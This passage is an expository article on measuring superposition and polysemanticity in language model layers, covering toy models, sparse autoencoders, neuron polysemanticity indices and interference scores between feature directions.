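# Measuring polysemanticity and superposition in language model layers: interference, effective dimensionality and activation sparsity

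## Features, neurons and what superposition means

A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents, such as "this text is French". A layer uses superposition when it stores several features along overlapping directions in its activations and a suitable readout can still recover the value of each one. In the strong case, the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Superposition would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. These neurons are a common obstacle for interpretability research, which tries to work out from a network's internals how it produces its outputs.

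Researchers cannot observe superposition directly in a trained language model, so they measure how much feature directions overlap (interference), how many dimensions the activations fill (effective dimensionality) and how many activation values are near zero (activation sparsity). A 2026 study of the language model Mamba took low effective dimensionality as support for the superposition hypothesis, the claim that networks store more features than they have neurons and that this makes neurons polysemantic. Evaluating that inference requires exact definitions of these terms.

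### Activations, neurons and feature directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of m numbers called the activation vector h, where m is the hidden size. The vector h is a point in an m-dimensional space, and each number is its coordinate along one axis.

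A neuron is one of these coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reserves the word for layers where something in the architecture, usually an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately, makes the axes special. The hidden units in a transformer's MLP blocks qualify. The residual stream, the running vector to which each transformer block adds its output, does not, because one could apply an invertible linear transformation to it, undo that transformation in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates. The word is also used more loosely for any activation coordinate, in which case a finding about "neurons" in a residual stream partly reflects an arbitrary choice of axes.

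The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular. They also consider letting any function of the input qualify, but this would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". Restricting the term to properties that humans understand would exclude, say, a chemical structure that a protein model learned before any chemist discovered it.

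The mathematics needs only that each feature i has a value f_i on each input and a direction w_i in activation space. The activation vector is then a weighted sum of directions:

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_n w_n = Wf

Here n is the number of features, f is the list of their values, and W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. If "this text is French" has value 1, "mentions a dog" has value 0.5 and every other feature is zero, then h is the French direction plus half the dog direction. The features may be complicated non-linear functions of the text; only the step from feature values to activations is linear.

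*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) states the linear representation hypothesis as the approximate version of this equation, h ≈ Wf on real inputs. Good evidence supports the hypothesis in many cases, but some evidence suggests that it does not always hold. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites representations of days and months that form circles in two-dimensional subspaces, which a single direction per feature does not describe well. It also notes that correlated one-dimensional features could produce such a circle, so the interpretation remains open.

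To read feature i back out of h, the simplest method is to project h onto w_i. For directions of length 1 this gives

w_i · h = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j

The sum on the right is interference, the unwanted contribution of the other features. It is zero when the directions are orthogonal, but an m-dimensional space can hold only m mutually orthogonal directions. The number of *nearly* orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with m, so a layer that still works with a little interference can represent many more features than it has dimensions.

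### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues built a very small network to test whether training ever uses that room. The network's advantage over a language model is that the experimenters choose the features.

The input is a vector f of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1, so S sets the feature sparsity: at S = 0.9 a feature is active on one input in ten. A matrix W compresses the n values into m < n hidden coordinates, h = Wf. The transpose of the same matrix expands h back to n values, a bias b shifts each of them, and a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, gives the output:

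f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between f and f′, weighting each feature's error by an importance I_i. As a control, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU.

With five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions, the number of features represented depends on sparsity. When the features are dense, the two most important ones get perpendicular directions and the other three are not represented, much as in principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions of greatest variance. At 80% sparsity, four features are represented as two antipodal pairs, in which two features share a line and point in opposite directions. At 90%, all five are represented, at the corners of a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 features in 20 dimensions show the same pattern. The linear control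 never represents more than the m most important features, at any sparsity.

The loss function explains the difference. For the linear network it behaves like

Σ_i I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i · w_j)²

The first term lowers the loss when the network gives a feature a full-length direction. The second raises the loss for every overlap, positive or negative, and in the linear case this penalty is always large enough that adding a feature beyond m does not reduce the loss. With the ReLU, on an input where only feature i is active, with value 1, the second term becomes Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU(w_i · w_j + b_j)², so a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss. A negative bias can also cancel small positive overlaps.

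The pentagon shows both effects. With directions of length 1, activating one feature produces a readout of 1 for itself, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 for each of the two far corners. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero. A bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours' readouts too, but it also lowers the active feature's own readout to 0.69, and training compensates by lengthening the directions.

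Superposition depends on sparsity because it works cleanly only when features are active one at a time. With five independent features at 90% sparsity, 59% of inputs contain no active feature, 33% contain exactly one and 8% contain two or more. At 80% sparsity, the share with two or more rises to 26%. Shi and colleagues give an example of how recovery can fail when several features are active at once. Three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, allow exact recovery of any single feature. If all three features are equally active, however, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

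Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of these results carry over to real networks. One reason for caution is that their main experiments use independent features, while features of real text are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained a similar network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. They found that interference can help when features are correlated. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so overlap between their directions lets an active "December" contribute to the reconstruction of "Christmas". A network may therefore place related features close together instead of spreading them out.

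### A definition in two conditions

Elhage and colleagues define superposition by counting: a layer has more features than dimensions. A count alone leaves open whether anything can recover the features from the layer. Shi and colleagues therefore adopt a definition from Prieto and colleagues that tests geometry and recovery separately. For a chosen tolerance ε, a set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

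1. **Interference.** Every feature in the set has a direction that overlaps the direction of at least one other feature in the set, so that w_i · w_j ≠ 0.
2. **Recoverability.** One decoder ψ, a function from h to estimates of the feature values, achieves R_i² ≥ 1 − ε for every feature in the set.

The recovery score compares the decoder's average squared error with the feature's own variance:

R_i² = 1 − E[(f_i − ψ(h)_i)²] / Var(f_i)

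A score of 1 is perfect recovery, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average value.

The definition does not require more features than dimensions, since two overlapping but recoverable features in a layer of a thousand dimensions satisfy it. Identifying the strong case, where features outnumber dimensions, therefore requires a separate count of features per dimension. That count is not enough to show that the definition is met. If a layer has more nonzero feature directions than dimensions, at least two must overlap, but some features may not overlap with any other, and recovery may fail.

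### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Both conditions concern feature directions, not neurons. An example from Shi and colleagues shows that neurons can be polysemantic without any interference between features. A layer has two neurons and two features, each stored on its own axis, with w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron then carries 0.71(f_1 − f_2) and the second 0.71(f_1 + f_2), so both are polysemantic. The directions are still orthogonal, however, so projecting onto either one returns its feature exactly, with no interference. Rotation can change polysemanticity, which depends on the axes, but it never changes the overlap between directions.

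Rotation is one of several ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. A network that multiplies two inputs x and y can use the identity 4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)², with its neurons approximating the two squares. Each neuron then responds to both x and y, even though the layer has room to represent them separately. One could instead count x + y and x − y as the features, in which case each neuron responds to only one, so whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on the observer's list of features. A network might also encode a property non-linearly, so that the property has no single direction. In the extreme case, the network could memorise inputs as dense binary codes with no meaningful components, but the known constructions need very precise weights, which training seems unlikely to produce.

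Polysemanticity can also arise by chance. Shi and colleagues review experiments on networks with at least as many hidden dimensions as features, so every feature could have had its own neuron. Random initial weights sometimes pushed several features towards the same neuron, and regularisation or noise during training kept them there. Superposition is still a plausible cause of much of the polysemanticity in language models, but according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model.

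### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues use the smallest case of superposition, which can be computed by hand, to show how much depends on the decoder. Two independent features each take the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The layer has a single coordinate, with w_1 = +1 and w_2 = −1, so h = f_1 − f_2. A ReLU readout estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

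| Features (f_1, f_2) | Probability | h | ReLU readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | p² | 0 | (0, 0) |

The readout fails only in the last row, when both features are active and cancel. Its average squared error on each feature is therefore p², and since each feature has variance p(1 − p),

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

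This is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer. At a tolerance of 0.05, the two features count as in superposition when p is below about 0.048.

A linear readout does far worse on the same coordinate. If each feature has variance v, then h has variance 2v, and the covariance of f_1 with h is v. The best linear prediction of f_1 from h has an R² equal to their squared correlation, v²/(v · 2v) = 1/2. This value does not depend on p, so making the features rarer does not help. For small tolerances, Prieto and colleagues would classify this pair as *non-linear* superposition, in which some decoder recovers the features but no linear decoder does.

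Sharing the coordinate also gives a lower error than using it for only one feature. At p = 0.1, the shared code with its ReLU readout has a total squared error of 2p² = 0.02. Storing the first feature perfectly and always reporting the second as absent has an error of p = 0.1, or 0.09 if the readout outputs the second feature's average instead.

The example matters for measurement in trained models because researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, which is a linear readout fitted to labelled data. A feature can get a mediocre probe score even when a non-linear readout recovers it almost perfectly.

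### Sparse autoencoders

In these small cases the experimenter knows the feature directions W and the feature values f. In a trained language model, researchers can observe only the activations and don't know W, f or even the number of features n. PCA returns at most m directions, where m is the dimension of the layer, which is too few if the layer has more than m features. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a longer list of directions from the activations alone.

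An SAE takes in one activation vector h and gives out two things: a long list z of mostly zero numbers, and a reconstruction ĥ of the original vector. It computes them in two steps:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ is a ReLU or something similar. The list z has many more entries than h, and each entry is the weight of one column of W_dec in the reconstruction. These columns, together called the dictionary, are the SAE's candidate feature directions, and the entries of z are its candidate feature values. The names can be confusing because the SAE's *encoder* corresponds to the decoder ψ in the definition of superposition, since both map activations to feature values, while the SAE's decoder corresponds to W.

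Training minimises a loss with two terms:

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, the reconstruction term prevents the encoder from producing sparse labels that do not preserve the activation, and the sparsity term prevents it from spreading every activation over many small entries. The constant λ sets the trade-off between the two. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the sparsity term as a competition in which a feature keeps its magnitude only by contributing to the reconstruction.

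In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 directions. They aimed for an average of 80 or 160 active entries per token, so on average at most about 1% of the dictionary is in use at once. They penalised the number of nonzero entries instead of their total size, and the SAEs learn a separate threshold for each entry, below which the entry is set to zero.

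A good reconstruction does not prove that an SAE's dictionary entries, the columns of W_dec, match the directions the model uses, and the SAE may split one feature across several entries. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Researchers also choose the dictionary's size before training, so it does not measure how many features the layer has. In one SAE for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million of the 34 million entries were live.

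## Measuring how many things one neuron responds to

Researchers can score polysemanticity without an SAE because it is a property of individual neurons. They find the inputs that activate a neuron and count how many different kinds there are. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two examples from the image classifier ResNet50. One neuron responds strongly to lipstick and wild boars. Another responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

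Early counts for language models relied on people reading the inputs. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues started instead from more than 100 labelled features, including the language of a text. They trained classifiers to detect each feature from at most k neurons of an MLP layer, using seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

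With k = 1, this is a search for the best single neuron. If that neuron fires on nearly all French text but also on much other text, it may be polysemantic, or it may represent a broader feature such as "this text is in a Romance language". Gurnee and colleagues found early-layer neurons that each responded to many unrelated word sequences, and middle-layer neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature, such as Python code. They did not think it was possible to say conclusively whether a neuron is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to exactly one feature. A probe tests only for features that someone has labelled, so it can miss other features the neuron responds to.

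### Grouping a neuron's inputs

Clustering methods work without a predefined list of features. They take the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and convert each one to an embedding, a vector chosen so that inputs with similar meanings lie close together. They then look for groups among the embeddings.

*DUNE* (2026) applies a simple version to an image model. It takes the 30 images that activate a neuron most and splits their embeddings into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k group centres. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two centres. K-means returns two groups even if the images don't form two, so only the distance between the centres is informative, and the method can't distinguish a neuron with two meanings from one with five.

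Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, let the number of groups vary from two to five. Their Polysemanticity Index (PSI) uses the 50 image patches that most activate a ResNet-50 neuron and keeps the grouping with the highest average silhouette. For one patch, the silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

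where a is the patch's mean distance to its own group and b its mean distance to the nearest other group. A patch with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 has a silhouette of 0.75, and a patch halfway between two groups has a silhouette of 0. PSI also scores how well the groups match the dataset's class labels and how clearly each group matches a single text description. It compares each of the three scores with chance, rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies them.

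Gupta and Kumar's chance comparison for the silhouette cannot separate real groups from accidental ones. They recompute the silhouette after rotating all the embeddings at random, but a rotation leaves the distances between embeddings unchanged, so the result should be the same apart from variation caused by the random starting points of k-means. The comparison for class labels, which shuffles the group assignments, does not have this problem.

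Later layers of ResNet-50 scored higher on PSI than earlier ones, whereas the clearest polysemantic neurons in the Pythia models were in early layers. The models are very different, but the different measures may also contribute to the contrast. PSI is higher when a neuron's responses form a few tidy groups that are easy to name, and the responses of a neuron that responds to dozens of unrelated phrases would not form such groups.

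Clustering also works on text. *NeuronScope* (2026) found several well-separated groups among the text segments that activate one neuron in the fifth layer of Llama-3.1-8B. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) builds its embeddings from a neuron's input weights, so it compares texts only in the respects that affect that neuron. It then merges nearby examples into groups, up to a chosen distance of 0.5. A smaller distance would give more groups, so the count partly depends on that choice. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues similarly criticize methods that fix the number of groups by hand.

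The number of concepts a neuron appears to respond to also depends on which inputs are examined. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that, in a Llama model, a neuron's activations for different concepts form roughly bell-shaped distributions with limited overlap. If one concept usually produces activations near 5 and another produces activations near 2, a list of the top 50 inputs would contain only the first concept, and the neuron would look monosemantic.

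### The Dirichlet Process Polysemanticity Index

In *DPMI*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Gupta and Kumar infer the number of groups from the data. Their Dirichlet Process Polysemanticity Index (DPMI) fits a Gaussian mixture model for each neuron, which treats a set of points as draws from several bell-shaped clouds, called components, each with its own centre, spread and share of the points.

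An ordinary mixture model requires choosing the number of components in advance. A Dirichlet process prior allows any number but favours a small one. The prior is equivalent to assigning points to components one at a time. After N points, the next point joins a component that already has N_k points with probability N_k/(N + α), and starts a new component with probability α/(N + α). Fitting the model combines this preference with the positions of the points, so the fitted model keeps an extra component only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the preference for fewer components.

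The number of components still depends on the constant α. For 50 points, the prior alone gives an expected count of about 4.5 at α = 1 and about 1.4 at α = 0.1. A single skewed or curved group may also need several Gaussians to describe it, so the number of components need not equal the number of meanings.

DPMI therefore weights the number of components by how distinct they are. For two components with distributions P and Q, let M = (P + Q)/2 be their equal mixture. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is

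JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P/M) over points drawn from P. With logarithms to base 2, JS is 0 when the components are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. DPMI uses the mean over all pairs of components. If the weighting is a plain product, three components with a mean divergence of 0.9 give a score of 2.7, while three that nearly coincide, with a mean of 0.1, give 0.3.

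This keeps near-duplicate components from inflating the score. However, JS stops growing once two components no longer overlap, so two breeds of dog could add as much to the score as lipstick and wild boars if the model separates both pairs cleanly.

Gupta and Kumar tested DPMI in two settings where they could check it against an independent answer. On a toy benchmark, its Spearman correlation with the true degree of polysemanticity was 0.755, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Its AUROC was 0.877, meaning that a randomly chosen polysemantic neuron outscored a randomly chosen monosemantic one about 88% of the time. DPMI did better than seven other measures on this benchmark.

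The second test used a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Such networks often represent numbers through sine and cosine waves, so a Fourier analysis, which breaks a neuron's response into waves of different frequencies, provides a check that does not depend on clustering. The Spearman correlation with this check was only 0.255.

The p-value for that correlation is below 10⁻⁸, mostly because of the number of neurons. A correlation this weak would be that significant with only about 500. It is more useful to compare how often DPMI would put two random neurons in the right order. If the scores and the true values are roughly jointly normal, it would do so about 78% of the time on the toy benchmark and 59% of the time in the transformer, compared with 50% for guessing.

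The gap may arise because the features in the transformer do not form groups. When a neuron responds to two frequencies, its activation rises and falls smoothly across the inputs, with no separate group of points for each frequency. The Fourier analysis may also capture a somewhat different property from the one DPMI is meant to measure. Either way, the toy result does not show that DPMI can rank neurons accurately in a network that learned its own features, and the transformer result suggests that it may not.

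This makes DPMI's findings about larger models hard to interpret. Across six architectures, language models scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than vision models, but neither test establishes that a given score means the same thing for text as for images. The benefit of inferring the number of groups also seems modest. Removing the Dirichlet process prior, which Gupta and Kumar call essential, lowers the correlation by only 0.040 to 0.045. When they used DPMI to divide a fixed SAE budget, the reconstruction R² for the most polysemantic quarter of neurons rose by 0.010.

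### Shared words and shared meanings

Even an accurate count of groups can mislead when one word has several meanings. Suppose a neuron responds to the word "bank" wherever it occurs. Its top inputs will include some sentences about lenders and others about rivers. An embedding that captures meaning will put them in two well-separated groups, and the neuron will score as polysemantic even though it responds to a single word.

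In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much of the similarity between activations comes from shared words and how much from shared meanings. They paired sentences in four ways and compared the MLP activations at the target word.

| | Same word | Different word |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning** | "bank" and "bank", both lenders | "bank" (lender) and a synonym |
| **Different meaning** | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) | "bank" and an unrelated word |

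The study used 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have marked each word's sense. The nine models, all from 2023 or earlier, ranged from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to LLaMA-2, with 70 billion.

In all nine, two uses of the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than two different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the difference as a ratio:

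R_lex = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same)

Suppose sharing a word adds A to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds B, and the two effects add up, as they approximately did here. Then R_lex = (A − B)/(A + B), and the word's share of the total is (1 + R_lex)/2. In GPT-2, R_lex falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share falls from 87% to about 65%.

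Part of this effect is unavoidable. A word has the same token embedding whatever its meaning, and later layers need context to separate its senses. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at the word "bank" it can use only the preceding text as context, which may not settle the meaning. BERT uses the text on both sides, and its R_lex falls further, to 0.21.

SAEs do not eliminate polysemanticity. Ait Hou and Hwa report that, in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18 to 36% of the SAE features active on ambiguous words blend the words' senses. They count a feature as blending two senses if it fires for both and its average activation differs by less than half a standard deviation between them. For GPT-2, an SAE with four times as many features gave similar percentages. Gouki, Furuta and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation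 of Polysemous Words* that reconstruction error and sparsity do not test how well SAE features capture meaning.

The 18 to 36% is better read as the share of active features that do not distinguish a word's senses, because the criterion does not show that these features represent word forms. A feature for "this word is a noun" would also treat both senses of "bank" alike. One GPT-2 feature blended the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and fired on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa take it to encode word form, but a feature that fires on so many words cannot identify any one of them.

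Estimates of how much shared words inflate polysemanticity scores also vary with the method. About 57% of the pairs of ambiguous-word inputs that activated the same supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word form. When Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted the scores of GPT-2 neurons that reliably detect particular words, only 6.5 to 10.4% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic lost that label. They consider this a lower bound because the adjustment covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. The adjustment also needs sense labels, so it would be difficult to apply to ordinary text. A simpler precaution is to check whether a neuron's top inputs share a word before counting their meanings separately.

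### What a high score leaves open

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things, even after researchers have ruled out shared words, is not proof of superposition, because the score depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the axes can make every neuron polysemantic while the feature directions stay orthogonal, as in the earlier two-neuron example.

This is less of a concern in MLP layers than in the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary. But even in MLP layers, activation functions only partly align features with neurons, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that individual neurons in image models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

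Features that share a neuron by chance, as *What Causes Polysemanticity?* describes, can also produce a high score. To tell these cases apart from superposition, researchers need to estimate the feature directions, then count them and measure how much they overlap.

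## Interference as overlap between feature directions

Projecting an activation vector onto a feature's direction gives that feature's value plus interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. If the directions for "this text is French" and "mentions a dog" overlap by 0.1, a dog feature with value 1 adds 0.1 to the French readout, whatever language the text is in.

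### Tied and separate readouts

A readout of this kind is *tied*: it reads each feature along the same direction that the network uses to store it. A later layer need not do this. It can read feature i along a different vector v_i, which training adjusts separately. Shi and colleagues write the activation vector as h = Wf + ξ, where ξ is the part of h that the features do not account for. The readout then has three terms:

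v_i · h = (v_i · w_i) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i · w_j) f_j + v_i · ξ

The first term is the signal, the second is interference and the third is noise from the unexplained part. Interference now depends on how v_i overlaps the other feature directions, so two feature directions can overlap heavily without interfering. Suppose w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart. The tied readout of the first feature returns f_1 + 0.5 f_2. Reading along v_1 = (1, −0.58) returns f_1 alone, because v_1 is perpendicular to w_2. However, v_1 is slightly longer than w_1, so it picks up more of ξ.

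A separate readout can remove all interference in this way if no feature direction is a weighted sum of the others, which is possible only when there are at most m features. With more features than dimensions, some error remains. Shi and colleagues calculate the minimum error for uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance σ², and with ξ = 0. A perfect linear readout would need the n × n matrix of overlaps VᵀW, where the columns of V are the readout vectors, to equal the identity matrix. But VᵀW has rank at most m, so the total squared error is at least σ²(n − m). For a tied readout along directions of length 1, the minimum is n/m times as large, or σ²n(n − m)/m.

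These limits do not apply to non-linear readouts, such as the ReLU in the toy model. They also depend on the features being uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues point out that if the features' covariance matrix has rank m or less, the directions can be arranged so that interference reinforces the signal, as in PCA.

### Four scores for the same directions

An interference score reduces all pairwise overlaps to one number. Most scores use the cosine between two directions, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Two arrangements of six features in three dimensions show how much the choice of score matters. In the first, the features form three opposite pairs, one along each axis. In the second, they lie along the six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron, so every pair has a cosine of 0.45 or −0.45.

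| Score | How to compute it | Three opposite pairs | Icosahedron lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute cosine | Average over all pairs, ignoring signs | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Mean squared cosine | Average of the squares over all pairs | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Largest cosine | Maximum over all pairs, ignoring signs | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Summed squared overlap | For one feature, sum of the squares over all others | 1.00 | 1.00 |

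The icosahedron arrangement has more than twice as much interference as the other arrangement when measured by mean absolute cosine, but less than half as much when measured by largest cosine. Each of the two scores based on squares is the same for both arrangements.

The largest cosine, called the coherence, bounds the worst-case interference. If at most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, interference on any tied readout is at most k times the coherence. With a coherence of 0.2, five active features could at worst produce a false reading of 1, as strong as a real one. The mean squared cosine is a better measure of typical interference, because the expected squares of the features' contributions add when the features are independent and have mean zero.

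Elhage and colleagues use the summed squared overlap to check whether a feature shares its dimension. They project every other feature's direction, at its full length, onto the unit vector along w_i, then add up the squares of these projections. The sum is 0 if w_i is orthogonal to all the others. If the sum is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate the direction as strongly as feature i itself does.

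For random directions, the summed squared overlap per feature grows with the number of features, but the average does not. In 768 dimensions, the mean squared cosine is 1/768, or about 0.0013, for any number of directions, while the sum is about 2 for 1,536 directions and about 20 for 15,360. An average cosine therefore gives almost no information about how many features a layer has.

### The least possible overlap

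When n directions of length 1 share m < n dimensions, their squared overlaps must add up to at least a certain total:

Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)² ≥ n(n − m)/m

The proof uses the matrix G = WᵀW, whose entries are the dot products w_i · w_j. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared eigenvalues therefore add up to at least n²/m. This sum equals the sum of the squared entries of G. The diagonal entries contribute n, so the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m.

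The total reaches this minimum when the m eigenvalues are equal, meaning that the directions cover all dimensions evenly. (The ratio in this argument, the squared sum of the eigenvalues over the sum of their squares, is the participation ratio, which researchers also apply to activations.)

The Welch bound on the largest cosine follows from the same result. The sum runs over n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and the largest square cannot be smaller than the average one, so

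max |w_i · w_j| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

Directions meet this bound only if they cover the dimensions evenly and every pair has the same absolute cosine, as the icosahedron lines do. In a real space, such a set has at most m(m + 1)/2 directions. When n is much larger than m, the bound stays close to 1/√m.

In the toy model's pentagon, the cosine between two feature directions is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for non-neighbours. The squared cosines add up to 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 1.5 per feature, or 7.5 in total, which is the minimum (5 × 3/2) for five unit directions in a plane. The largest absolute cosine, 0.81, is above the Welch bound of 0.61.

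For uncorrelated features of variance σ², the pentagon's tied linear readout has a total error of 7.5σ², which is worse than the 5σ² from ignoring the activations and guessing each feature's average value. Yet the toy model recovers the features well from this arrangement when they are sparse. About 87% of the total squared overlap comes from negative cosines, and the ReLU removes their effect whenever only one feature is active. Scores that ignore signs therefore give the most weight to overlaps that cause no error in that case.

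### Feature capacity

Feature capacity turns a feature's summed squared overlap into the fraction of a dimension it receives:

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

The sum includes j = i, so a feature orthogonal to all the others has a capacity of 1. For directions of length 1, the formula becomes 1 / (1 + summed squared overlap). Each direction in the pentagon has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5, and the five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this quantity feature dimensionality. In their toy model with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, its values clustered at particular fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra.

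For uncorrelated features of equal variance and ξ = 0, the capacity C_i is also the R² for recovering feature i with a linear readout that projects h onto w_i and rescales the result. Each feature in an opposite pair therefore has an R² of 1/2, the same limit as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension. In the pentagon, multiplying the tied readout by 2/5 reduces its total error from 7.5σ² to 3σ², the lowest possible for any linear readout.

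The total error of any linear readout of n features is at least σ²(n − m), so their R² values, and therefore their capacities, cannot add up to more than m. A low capacity limits only this kind of linear readout.

### Random and positive vectors as baselines

An interference score is hard to interpret without a baseline for unrelated vectors. In m dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√m, so its mean absolute value is about √(2/(πm)). At m = 768, the hidden size of the smallest Mamba model, this is about 0.029.

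The Welch bound, a lower limit on the largest absolute cosine in a set of directions, is about 0.034 for 7,680 directions in 768 dimensions. The mean absolute cosine can be lower, such as 0.029, because the bound applies only to the largest. Among 7,680 random directions, which form about 29 million pairs, the largest absolute cosine would be about 0.2, roughly six times the bound. A score of 0.2 would therefore be very high if it is a mean, but unremarkable if it is a maximum.

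A further score, which lies between these two, is each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature, averaged over all features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports this score for its benchmark, which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features. The benchmark has 16,384 nearly random directions in 768 dimensions and scores about 0.15. The score rises only slowly as features are added. By the paper's calculation, even ten trillion random directions would score below 0.1 in a layer of 6,000 dimensions, so a wide layer with an enormous number of features can score lower than a narrow one with a few thousand.

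These baselines assume that positive and negative entries are equally likely. Vectors with only positive entries overlap strongly even when they are unrelated. If the m entries of each vector are independent, with mean μ and mean square q, then when m is large the dot product of two vectors is about mμ² and each squared length is about mq, so the cosine is about μ²/q. Half-normal entries (the absolute values of standard normal numbers) have μ = √(2/π) and q = 1, which gives a cosine of about 2/π, or 0.64. This is more than twenty times the mean absolute cosine of random directions in 768 dimensions. Applying a ReLU to standard normal numbers, which sets half of them to zero, still gives a cosine of about 0.32.

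The same effect can inflate scores computed from activations. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, and in other layers a coordinate's average may be far from zero. Centring, which subtracts each coordinate's average over many inputs, removes this source of overlap. The 2026 Mamba study's interference score of 0.58 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which vectors it compares and whether they were centred.

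Activation vectors can overlap because they share a feature, even after centring, so their overlap does not measure interference between feature directions. For example, two French texts have similar activation vectors partly because they share the feature "this text is French". Their vectors would overlap even if the feature directions were all orthogonal.

### Overlap in trained models

The rows of a trained language model's output-embedding matrix are vectors that are available without an SAE. Each token in the vocabulary has one row, and the model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's row and the final activation vector. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treated each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction. They computed the cosine between every pair of rows in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models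 ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters.

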